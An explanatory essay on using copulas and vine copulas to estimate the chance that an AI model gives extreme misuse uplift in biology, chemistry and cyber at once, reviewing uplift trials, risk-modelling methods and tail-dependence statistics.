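# Can Vine Copulas Estimate the Joint Extreme Risk of Correlated AI Misuse Uplifts?

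## Misuse uplift, joint risk and copulas

AI developers and government institutes test how much new AI models would help someone planning harm. They evaluate each domain of misuse, such as biology, chemistry or cyber attack, separately and report a result for each. Anyone preparing for the worst case also needs to know the chance that a single model helps unusually much in several domains at once. Statisticians face the same problem in finance, insurance and environmental science, where one standard tool is the copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Vine copulas, which build a copula for many quantities from links between pairs, are a popular form.

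Single-domain results barely constrain the chance of extreme results in several domains at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 5% chance of an extreme result in each of three domains. If the three results are independent, the chance of all three together is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If one underlying ability drives all three, so that they are extreme together or not at all, the chance is 1 in 20. Both figures are consistent with the same single-domain results, although they differ by a factor of 400.

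Published evaluations assess the domains separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report from Shanghai AI Lab, has separate tests for cyber offence and for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the effect of AI on cyber risk alone. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) cover four domains in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, found that the model helped materially only in the radiological domain, and concluded that evaluators must treat each domain independently. Each participant worked in a single domain, and everyone who had AI help used the same unreleased model, so the study provides only one joint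 observation, made up of the four domain results for that model.

Risk modellers who combine quantities mostly assume independence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, calls this assumption "rarely justified" because capabilities tend to be positively correlated. Its example is a model that is good at creating malware and so probably also good at evading detection. Both are cyber skills, though, and whether biological capabilities are correlated with cyber ones is a separate empirical question. The only radiological result in the study by Gupta and colleagues is weak evidence against assuming that the two must be correlated.

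### Uplift, test scores and harm

Misuse uplift is how much access to an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. If a novice would succeed 2% of the time with a search engine and 10% of the time with a search engine and the model, the uplift is 8 percentage points. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is the person's performance with AI and H is their performance without it. In this example, the ratio is 5. It becomes infinite when the person cannot do the task at all without AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a novel capability. Both measures use a person with ordinary tools as the baseline, so they exclude help that a search engine would have given just as well.

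A benchmark score leaves out this comparison because it measures only how the model does by itself on a fixed set of questions. A model can score very well without helping its user much. In Gupta and colleagues' chemistry results, for example, expert graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, yet participants with the model did not write materially better plans than participants with internet search. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the relevant scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans that people revised with the model's help. The model met the study's bar for expert-level instruction in all four domains, but met the bar for material uplift in only one.

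Uplift leads to harm only if somebody wants to attack, obtains materials, chooses a target and gets past its defences. For this reason, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output. Even within a single domain, uplift on an early step may not carry over to a later one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. It also reports that a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing multi-stage work, at least with the models of mid-2025. An estimate of joint uplift therefore has to specify which tasks it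 covers, and it falls well short of an estimate of joint attacks.

### Marginals, exceedances and rank correlation

Five invented AI models are enough to introduce the vocabulary. The figures are uplifts in percentage points.

| Model | Biology uplift | Cyber uplift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 9 |

A marginal distribution is the probability distribution of one quantity, ignoring the others. The biology marginal here is the biology column, with the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 each having probability one fifth. An exceedance is the event that a quantity passes a chosen high threshold. With thresholds of 7 points for biology and 6 for cyber, models D and E pass both and the other models pass neither, so the exceedance rate is 40% in each domain and the joint exceedance rate is also 40%. If the two domains were independent, the joint rate would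 be 16%. Swapping the cyber figures of D and E with those of A and B leaves both marginals unchanged, because each column still holds the same five numbers, but it reduces the joint exceedance rate to zero.

The most familiar measure of how two columns move together is the correlation coefficient, which runs from -1 to 1 and reflects how closely the points follow a straight line. For the original table it is 0.90. Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is calculated by checking, for every pair of models, whether the one with more biology uplift also has more cyber uplift. Of the ten pairs that five models make, nine agree and one (A against B) disagrees, so tau is (9 - 1)/10 = 0.8. In general, tau is the chance that two observations drawn at random have the same order on both quantities, minus the chance that they have opposite orders.

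A single very large value can change the correlation without changing tau. If model E's cyber uplift were 59 points instead of 9, the correlation would fall to 0.76, even though the leading model in both domains had only moved further ahead in one. Tau would stay at 0.8 because no ranking changed. This is an advantage when measuring uplift, which is probably skewed, with most models giving little help and a few giving a lot. But tau averages agreement over the whole range, so two data sets with equal tau can differ a good deal in how often their highest values coincide.

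### Sklar's theorem

Changing E's figure altered the cyber marginal and left the ordering alone. Sklar's theorem turns this separation into a general result. For any quantities X1 to Xd with marginals F1 to Fd and joint distribution F, there is a copula C such that

F(x1, ..., xd) = C(F1(x1), ..., Fd(xd)).

The left side is the probability that every quantity is at or below its stated value. On the right, each marginal converts a value into a percentile, and the copula converts the percentiles into the joint probability. For example, the 95th percentile might be an uplift of 12 points in biology and 30 points in cyber, but both become 0.95, which has no units. *Simplified vine copula models* (Nagler, 2025) states the theorem for continuous quantities, where exactly one copula fits, and describes C as the joint distribution of the percentiles. The marginals fully describe each domain on its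 own, and the copula fully describes the dependence between them. For continuous quantities, Kendall's tau depends only on the copula. The ordinary correlation coefficient also depends on the marginals, which is why it changed when E's figure did.

For two domains the joint exceedance follows with a little arithmetic. If the thresholds sit at percentiles u and v, then

P(both exceed) = 1 - u - v + C(u, v).

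In this example, both thresholds are at the 95th percentile. If the two quantities are independent, the copula is the product of the percentiles, so C = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and the joint probability is 0.0025, or 1 in 400. If they always share the same percentile, C = 0.95 and the joint probability is 1 in 20. The calculation uses no information about biology or cyber other than the percentiles.

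With a copula, biologists can estimate the biology marginal for uplift and security researchers the cyber one, each from their own studies, without having to judge the other's field. A new biology trial changes only the biology marginal. Sklar's theorem guarantees that a suitable copula exists but does not show how to find it. The choice of copula matters most at the extremes. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) compares two common copulas, the Gaussian and the t, on identical marginals and gets much higher joint extreme probabilities from the t. Unlike the Gaussian, the t has upper tail dependence, meaning that the chance of an extreme in one quantity, given an extreme in the other, does not fall to zero however high the threshold goes. Ordinary observations do not settle which copula is right. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) works out the case in which a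 copula correctly describes all but the largest outcomes yet carries no information about dependence in the adverse scenario.

### Why banks model joint extremes

Stress testing means setting one or more risk factors to a deliberately extreme value and working out the effect on everything else. Bank regulators require it periodically, and Touzet and colleagues describe the usual form as a fixed, severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession or a sharp fall in markets, which a bank must show it would survive. Banks also estimate Value-at-Risk, the loss they expect not to exceed with, say, 95% probability, and expected shortfall, the average loss in the remaining 5% of cases. All of these depend on how risks move together. A bank can usually absorb a bad year in either mortgages or corporate loans, and it holds both partly in the hope that their bad years will not coincide. Whether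 they will can't be worked out from the default rates for each kind of loan, however accurate. Copulas offered a way to keep the separate default estimates and add the missing dependence. Their record in this role is mixed at best. A famous article described the Gaussian copula as the formula that killed Wall Street, and Nagler reports that reviewers still invoke it against new work on vines. A stress scenario for misuse would similarly set cyber uplift to an extreme value and estimate how that changes the odds of extreme uplift in biology and chemistry.

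### Copulas in AI risk research

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for using copulas to model AI risk. Perrier breaks a process into stages, gives each stage a distribution of cost or delay, links the stages, and simulates the total many times. Data on AI failures are scarce, so Perrier borrows "lookalike" distributions from comparable processes. For example, the picking times of an older warehouse robot can substitute for those of an AI-driven one, with a small added chance of an extreme breakdown. As real data arrive, the modeller refits the distribution.

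Perrier demonstrates the method on a hypothetical delivery chain whose three stages are forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. One simulation links the stages with a Gaussian copula. Another uses a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between states such as working, minor failure and major failure with fixed probabilities. In the copula version, putting AI into all three stages cuts the chance that the total passes 30 from 17% to 5%, but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from about 50 to 63. In the Markov version, the chance of passing 100 rises from 4% to 11%. Assumed parameters drive both results, so they are evidence about the method, not about AI. The example includes no misuse, uplift data or vine copula. Its template of separate marginals, an explicit link and a simulation still applies to uplift, as does the idea of borrowing distributions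 when data are scarce.

Touzet and colleagues cover copulas much more briefly, in one paragraph and one table row of their survey of risk-modelling methods. They recommend copulas for modelling statistical interdependence without assuming what causes what, and give the example of AI progress that strengthens both cyber attacks and cyber defence. They also caution that choosing the right copula can be difficult. They do not fit any models, and when they discuss what the field should do next, their example of a method that handles dependence is Bayesian networks, which model causes explicitly. Perrier is a co-author of the survey, so the two papers are not independent endorsements.

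A third proposal, *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), concerns companies that sell AI services with a cap on each customer's usage and could see costs jump across all their customers at once. It lists copulas among the mature tools for such shocks but acknowledges that there are no historical loss data from which to fit a tail-dependence parameter directly, so estimates have to rely on analogies such as cloud outages.

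Nobody appears to have fitted a copula to uplift results or to dangerous-capability evaluations. Six searches, five of preprints from 2025 onward and one of the wider web, had found no examples by December 2026, though they could easily have missed some. The nearest work, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), fitted copulas to the errors of 67 language models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed together on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula calibrated on every pair of models predicted 2.3%, and a Clayton copula, which links the failures more tightly at the extreme, predicted 2.6%. Seventeen joint failures are few, but the 95% interval for the observed rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above both predictions. The Gaussian copula also underestimated joint failures among 18 models on 63 programming problems.

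Chen notes that with three or more quantities, the pairwise relationships do not determine how often all of them are extreme together. Chen's variables are models and the extreme event is failure, but the same mathematics applies to uplift, where the variables would be domains and the extreme event would be too much success. The three pairwise correlations between biology, chemistry and cyber would therefore not determine the probability that uplift is extreme in all three domains.

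Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependence explicitly can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. They also note that the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten. Three domains have only three pairs, but there is little evidence for estimating their dependence, because a study the size of the one by Gupta and colleagues adds a single joint observation. Leaving dependence out does not avoid the problem, since assuming independence is also a choice of copula, and it produced the answer of 1 in 8,000 in the opening example.

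To apply a vine copula to uplift, an analyst first defines the joint event and each domain's marginal distribution, then measures dependence at the extremes and assembles the pairwise links into a vine for stress scenarios. The analyst then looks for evidence that uplifts rise together, checks whether the dependence stays stable, and calculates and reports the joint risk.

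## Defining the joint event and each domain's uplift distribution

"Joint extreme risk" can refer to several events, and dependence can make some more likely and others less likely. Suppose a model's uplift has a 1% chance of passing a high threshold in each of three domains: biology, chemistry and cyber attack. The table compares independent domains with completely dependent ones, where uplift passes either all three thresholds or none.

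| Event | Independent domains | Completely dependent domains |
|---|---|---|
| At least one domain passes | 2.97% | 1% |
| At least two domains pass | 0.03% | 1% |
| All three domains pass | 1 in a million | 1% |

Both columns have the same number of exceedances. A million such models would produce about 30,000, with 10,000 in each domain. If the domains are independent, these are spread across about 29,700 models, nearly all of which pass only one threshold. If the domains are completely dependent, they fall on only 10,000 models, each of which passes all three thresholds.

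Positive correlation between the domains therefore means that fewer models pass at least one threshold, which helps a developer that has to act whenever any threshold is passed. It also makes it more likely that a government will have to deal with biological, chemical and cyber threats from the same model. "The joint risk" could refer to either event unless the analyst specifies which.

### Total harm, and attacks that need two abilities

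A third option is to add up the harm across domains. The expected total does not depend on how the domains are linked, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. If passing a threshold causes 100 units of harm in that domain and staying below it causes none, the expected total is 3 units whether the domains are independent or completely dependent. But the average total in the worst 1% of cases (the expected shortfall, a measure banks use) is 103 units if the domains are independent and 300 if they are completely dependent. Planners can therefore ignore dependence when budgeting for an average year, but complete dependence nearly triples the reserves they need for the worst years.

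Adding up harm across domains requires a common unit, which existing work lacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures cyber harm in US dollars, while the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios in Gupta and colleagues' study involve attacks intended to cause 100 or more casualties. Adding up uplifts instead would not solve this, because harm need not rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in laboratory work with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

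The expected total also stays fixed only as long as the harms simply add up. An attack that needs two abilities breaks this condition. Suppose that half of all AI models give an attacker a 2% chance of completing a biology step and the other half a 10% chance, and that the same is true of a cyber step. Each step then has an average chance of 6%. An attacker who tries two separate attacks, one of each kind, can expect 0.12 successes whatever the link between the two abilities. If a single attack needs both steps, its chance of success is the product of the two. When biology and cyber ability are unrelated across models, this averages 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%. When the same models are strong at both, it averages (0.02² + 0.10²)/2, or 0.52%. Here dependence raises the expected harm itself, by 44%. The general rule for two quantities X and Y is

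E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when X and Y tend to be high together.

Some biological work already draws on more than one ability. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly run biological design workflows by themselves, whereas GPT-4 could only give step-by-step instructions for the tools. Such agents could let users without programming skills use specialised biological models that they couldn't use before. Separate attacks can also interact. For example, a cyber attack that shuts hospitals does more damage during an outbreak. Murray and colleagues note that a capability may look tolerable until evaluators assess it together with another.

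For most purposes, an analyst should report both the "at least one" and the "all" probabilities. The first is the chance that a developer will have to respond in at least one domain, and the second is the chance of having to respond in every domain. The analyst should leave out a "total" until someone has put biological and cyber harm on one scale.

### What company frameworks and the EU Code ask for

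Company safety frameworks mostly address the "at least one" event. Gupta and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and found that all of them tie deployment to risk thresholds, though they test for those thresholds in quite different ways. According to Murray and colleagues, such frameworks set capability thresholds and assign mitigations to each, but do not measure the resulting risk. If passing any one threshold triggers a response, the developer mainly needs to know whether at least one domain passes. A count of threshold crossings does not distinguish two models that each pass one threshold from one model that passes two.

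Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies one scale, with levels CB-1 and CB-2, to chemical and biological risk together, but does not estimate how often both are extreme at once. In the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic discusses chemical and biological evaluations under separate headings, and both uplift trials concern biology. Anthropic reports cyber findings separately from chemical and biological ones in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

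The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also divides risk by area. Murray and colleagues list its systemic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first category covers four of the domains that Gupta and colleagues tested separately. Judging a model's overall risk still requires a rule for combining these areas, which separate findings do not provide.

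Gupta and colleagues recommend evaluating each domain "independently", meaning with separate tests, because general benchmarks did not predict where their model would help. This recommendation leaves open whether uplifts are statistically independent.

### What the probabilities range over

The phrase "a 1% chance of extreme uplift" is also ambiguous in another way. It can describe variation across AI models, where 1 model in 100 gives extreme uplift. It can describe uncertainty about one model, where evaluators have finished their tests and still see a 1% chance that its true uplift is extreme. Or it can describe variation across attackers and years, where a model's help is decisive for 1 attacker in 100, or in 1 year out of 100. All three interpretations are legitimate, but each has its own marginal distributions and copula.

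Two domains' uplifts can be strongly dependent across models even when the errors in their estimates for a single model are independent. In the earlier table of five invented models, biology and cyber uplift had a Kendall's tau of 0.8 across models. Now suppose that evaluators measure model C in a biology trial and a cyber trial with different participants. The biology trial might overstate uplift because its AI group happened to contain unusually able people. That would not affect the cyber trial, so the errors in the two estimates are independent.

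The difference between the two kinds of dependence depends on how much a model has been tested. For a new, untested model, the pattern across earlier models is the best available guide, so uncertainty about its uplifts starts with the same dependence. Testing then weakens this dependence. For example, suppose two uplifts follow Gaussian distributions with a correlation of 0.8 across models, and an analyst tests a new model once in each domain. If each test has an error variance equal to the variance across models, the correlation in the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.59. If the error variance is a tenth of that, the correlation falls to 0.17. Applying the across-model copula to a well-tested model would therefore greatly overstate the chance that its true uplift is well above the estimate in both domains.

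Shared mistakes work in the opposite direction. If the same team tests a model in both domains and prompts it badly, it will underestimate the uplift in both. This would make the uncertainties about the two uplifts dependent even if the true uplifts were unrelated across models.

Attackers add a further layer. People specialise, so the person who gains most from AI in a laboratory may be hopeless at breaking into networks. For an attacker and a model both drawn at random, the covariance between biology uplift B and cyber uplift C splits into two parts:

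Cov(B, C) = Cov(average B, average C) + average of Cov(B, C within a model).

The first term uses each model's average uplift in each domain, taken over attackers. It is positive if some models are better than others at everything. The second term compares people who use the same model, and is negative if those who gain a lot in one domain gain little in the other. The two terms could cancel, and a study of benchmark scores would detect only the first. The uplift trials covered here don't measure the second either, because none tests the same people in both domains. Changes over the years also link the domains, for example when the release of a powerful model helps every kind of attacker at once.

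Fitting a vine copula requires many joint observations, which will most likely come from results for many AI models. The most natural target is therefore variation across models, and the question is how likely the next frontier model, not yet tested, is to pass the thresholds in all three domains. Once test results come in, the analyst should update the dependence between domains as well as each domain's marginal distribution.

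### From benchmark scores to a distribution

Each domain needs a marginal distribution. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, have published the most detailed procedure for producing one. They developed the six-step procedure for cyber attacks but intend it for all the areas in the EU Code.

1. **Choose scenarios.** The analyst combines types of attacker, target and attack method. In cyber this gave 560 possible combinations, and Murray and colleagues kept a small set that was plausible, had historical precedent or gave AI a large role.
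2. **Split each scenario into parameters.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts that each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success breaks down further into the stages of the attack.
3. **Estimate the baseline without AI.** Historical rates, incident reports and expert reviewers supply the numbers. To see whether review works, Murray and colleagues slipped three false probabilities into a set of twelve, and the reviewer objected to all three.
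4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** They use benchmarks, which are cheap to run on any model. Uplift trials are more informative but cost more, and each covers only the models of its day.
5. **Map the indicators to the parameters.** Experts consider a particular benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest one that a model can reliably solve. They then estimate what each parameter would be if attackers had that model, and repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty.
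6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws random values for all the parameters many times, works out the annual harm for each draw, and so builds up a distribution.

For each estimate in step 5, experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. Murray and colleagues turn these answers into smooth curves. For a probability they use a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean heavily to either side. For a quantity such as the number of attempts they use a PERT distribution, a beta stretched over a range from a minimum a to a maximum b with its peak at m. Its mean is

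(a + 4m + b)/6.

If the minimum is 2 attempts a year, the most likely value is 5 and the maximum is 20, the mean is (2 + 4 × 5 + 20)/6 = 7. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the distribution extends further above that value than below it.

The procedure can produce a marginal for two of the three meanings. For one model, the draws in step 6 represent the experts' uncertainty. Murray and colleagues say they leave out the variation in outcomes from one attack to the next, so the spread of their results doesn't show how outcomes vary from year to year. To get variation across models, an analyst could put the benchmark scores of many models through the mapping from step 5 and collect the resulting uplifts. This extension is not in their paper. If the biology and cyber mappings both start from the same general benchmark, the two uplifts will rise together by construction, and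 a copula fitted to them would only reflect the analyst's choice of indicator.

The way the simulation samples experts can also create dependence between domains. For each draw, it picks one expert at random and uses all of that expert's parameters. Murray and colleagues do this because an expert who is pessimistic about one parameter may well be pessimistic about others. If the same experts estimated both biology and cyber uplift, each expert's general optimism or pessimism would link the two distributions. Using a separate panel for each domain, which is the usual advice, would remove that link. The choice of panel would therefore change the estimated joint risk even if the AI model stayed the same.

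Harm within a single domain is a product of parameters, so dependence between them affects even the average harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more attackers would probably try if success became more likely, and that they do not model this. Suppose there are either 10 or 30 attackers, equally likely, who each try once with a success chance of either 2% or 10%, also equally likely. If the number of attackers and the success chance are independent, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.06 = 1.2. If the larger group always coincides with the higher chance, the expected number is 1.6, a third more. Murray and colleagues mention copulas as a way to link events when nobody can identify their shared cause, but left them out for simplicity. When they can identify a cause, such as an attacker's skill, they add it to the model directly.

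### What the cyber risk models found

Murray and colleagues applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack, and divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. Their indicators were two cybersecurity benchmarks, BountyBench and Cybench, the latter a set of hacking competition tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the parameters for one of the risk models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models simulating experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

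In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated total risk above the baseline. Assuming that AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks raised the estimate significantly further. No single parameter accounted for the increase, since AI added attackers, attempts, successes and damage in proportions that varied by scenario. Of the fourteen tactics in the catalogue, gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage had the most uplift. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful.

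For the upper tail, the spread of the estimates matters more than their averages. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts estimated less risk than the humans and were less uncertain, especially at high levels of AI capability. A marginal built from the simulated estimates would therefore have its thinnest upper tail where the human experts were least sure.

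### What uplift trials have measured

Trials measure uplift directly, so they avoid the chain of judgement that starts from a benchmark. The largest in a physical laboratory is the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Novices had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a ratio of completion rates of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

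So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The people with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

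Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of questions and design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with a technical background mostly did one long task each. On three of the four question sets with an expert baseline, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

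The best evidence for chemistry is still the study by Gupta and colleagues, which had 45 to 47 people in each of its three chemical groups. Cyber has two recent trials. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had people of different skill levels attempt three complete attacks, in a trial run at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which hackers look for weaknesses with the owner's permission. They paired 40 people by experience and gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent for the eight-hour test.

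| Trial | Task | People | Result with AI | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory biology | 153 | 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology on a computer | 57 | 4.16 times the accuracy | 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written chemical attack plans | 137 | No material uplift | Significance tests only |
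| Aguirre and colleagues | Complete cyber attacks | 157 | 18 points more completions among novices on the easiest attack | Mostly not significant |
| Yu and colleagues | Penetration testing | 40 | Average score of 66, against 27 without AI | Significant (p < 0.001) |

The two biology intervals do not overlap, although both trials used novices and models from about the same period. The trials measured different things, and laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge, so neither result refutes the other. But "biology uplift" clearly isn't one quantity with one distribution. The choice of task shifts the marginal distribution more than the sampling error in either trial. The laboratory result is the closer match for a threat that ends in a physical weapon, though Hong and colleagues caution that it is not a worst-case estimate.

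In cyber, uplift depends heavily on the user's skill and the date of the model. Aguirre and colleagues found an uplift of 18 points for novices on the easiest attack but only 5 for technical participants, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. In the penetration test, 65% of the people with AI got into the internal network, compared with 15% of those without. Ignoring the matching, a rough 95% interval for that 50-point gap is 24 to 76 points. However, the best individual score was 158 without AI and 135 with it, so uplift could be small for the most dangerous attackers even where the average is high.

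The RAND results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total. Anyone who could install the agent could therefore solve challenges that trained people using 2025 chatbots could not. CSIS expects uplift to be uneven across domains because cyber operations happen entirely online and developers can easily check and reward coding skills, whereas biology needs materials and experiments. An analyst who pairs a cyber marginal from 2026 with a biology marginal from 2025 would be combining results from different models, and the joint distribution would not describe any real one.

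Safeguards also have to match. Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off, while half of the AI users in the RAND trial encountered refusals. In Gupta and colleagues' study, radiological uplift fell below the threshold after the developer retrained the model and tightened its content filter. Each marginal should therefore be defined for a specified task, user, model generation and set of safeguards, all kept the same across domains as far as possible.

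### The missing upper tail

Murray and colleagues warn that their estimates probably understate risk when harm has a fat tail, meaning very large values are rare but not negligible. An expert's three numbers describe uncertainty about an average, such as the average damage per attack, rather than the full range of outcomes. The PERT distribution adds to the problem because simulated values cannot exceed its maximum.

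The laboratory trial's results can illustrate how much the shape of a tail matters. For the 1.42-fold effect, a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm is Gaussian) with the same 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 gives an 85% chance that AI helps at all. This is close to Hong and colleagues' own figure of 85.5%, so the lognormal fits well in the middle of the distribution. It puts the chance of a fivefold uplift, the level that forecasters linked to a doubling of outbreak risk, at 1 in 27,000. Replacing the Gaussian with a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and keeping the same 95% interval raises that chance to about 1 in 400. Both calculations are illustrations based on the published interval. The trial's data can't show which distribution is right, because they contain almost no information about effects that large.

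Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tail risks separately. The standard method in insurance is to use an ordinary distribution up to a high threshold u and a generalised Pareto distribution above it:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ).

Here y is the distance above the threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When y is ten times σ, the probability is 1 in 22,000 if ξ is close to zero and 1 in 36 if ξ is 0.5. Insurers estimate ξ from many large claims. Nobody has such a record for misuse, so experts would have to estimate the chance of specific extreme outcomes, and the analyst would have to repeat the calculation for several values of ξ.

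Unlike harm, uplift has a natural ceiling. With the 6.6% completion rate of the internet group in the laboratory trial as a baseline, no AI model could add more than 93 percentage points or multiply success by more than about 15. Fat tails are therefore a problem mainly for "total" events, which involve damage. The marginals affect "all" events through the probability they assign to passing the threshold, and errors in those probabilities can multiply across domains. If all three domains had the 67-fold discrepancy between 1 in 27,000 and 1 in 400, the chance of extreme uplift in all three would differ by a factor of 67 under complete dependence and about 300,000 under independence.

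## Measuring dependence at the extremes

Independence and complete dependence are limiting cases, and the uplifts of real AI models probably fall somewhere between them. To estimate joint risk, an analyst needs to know how often an extreme result in one domain comes with an extreme result in another. Let U1 and U2 be a model's percentiles for biology and cyber uplift, written as numbers between 0 and 1. The upper tail dependence coefficient, λ, is the chance that U2 passes a high percentile u, given that U1 has passed it, in the limit as u approaches 1:

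λ = lim P(U2 > u | U1 > u) = lim (1 - 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 - u).

*Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the last expression, which is the probability of a joint exceedance divided by the probability of a single one. If λ is 0.4, about 40% of the models with the most extreme biology uplift also have equally extreme cyber uplift, and this share does not shrink as the threshold rises. If the domains are independent, the conditional probability is 1 - u, which approaches zero as u approaches 1, so λ is zero. The coefficient depends only on the copula and is the same whichever domain we condition on.

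### Why a correlation does not determine it

A correlation summarises the whole range of outcomes, most of which are ordinary. Two quantities with a Gaussian copula have a λ of zero even when their correlation is 0.99. If they instead have a t copula with four degrees of freedom, λ is 0.08 even when their correlation is zero. The pair with the higher correlation therefore has the lower tail dependence.

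Correlation is also hard to interpret when quantities are skewed. In *Four Theorems and a Financial Crisis*, Embrechts considers two lognormal quantities whose logarithms have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Their correlation cannot exceed 0.67, even if one completely determines the other, and infinitely many joint distributions give them a correlation of 0.6. If uplift is similarly skewed, a moderate correlation between two domains could be a sign of complete dependence.

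Kendall's tau can reach 1 whatever the shape of the marginals, but as an average over the whole range it doesn't determine λ either.

### Pairs whose limit is zero

Two quantities can have a λ of zero and still be dependent. The Gaussian copula and the Frank copula, another standard family, both have a λ of zero. With a Kendall's tau of 0.5, the Gaussian copula gives a 27% chance that cyber uplift exceeds its 99th percentile when biology uplift exceeds its own. The Frank copula gives 5%, and independence gives 1%. At the 99.9th percentile, the chances are 17%, 0.6% and 0.1%. All three approach zero as the percentile rises, but a government preparing for a 1-in-1,000 model needs to know how quickly they fall.

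In 1996 the statisticians Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn introduced a coefficient, η, that measures this speed. For u close to 1,

P(U1 > u and U2 > u) ≈ L × (1 - u)^(1/η),

where L changes only slowly as u rises. Independence gives (1 - u)², so η is 1/2. *Modeling spatial extremes using normal mean-variance mixtures* (2021) classes pairs with η above 1/2 as positively associated and pairs with η below 1/2 as negatively associated. The maximum is 1.

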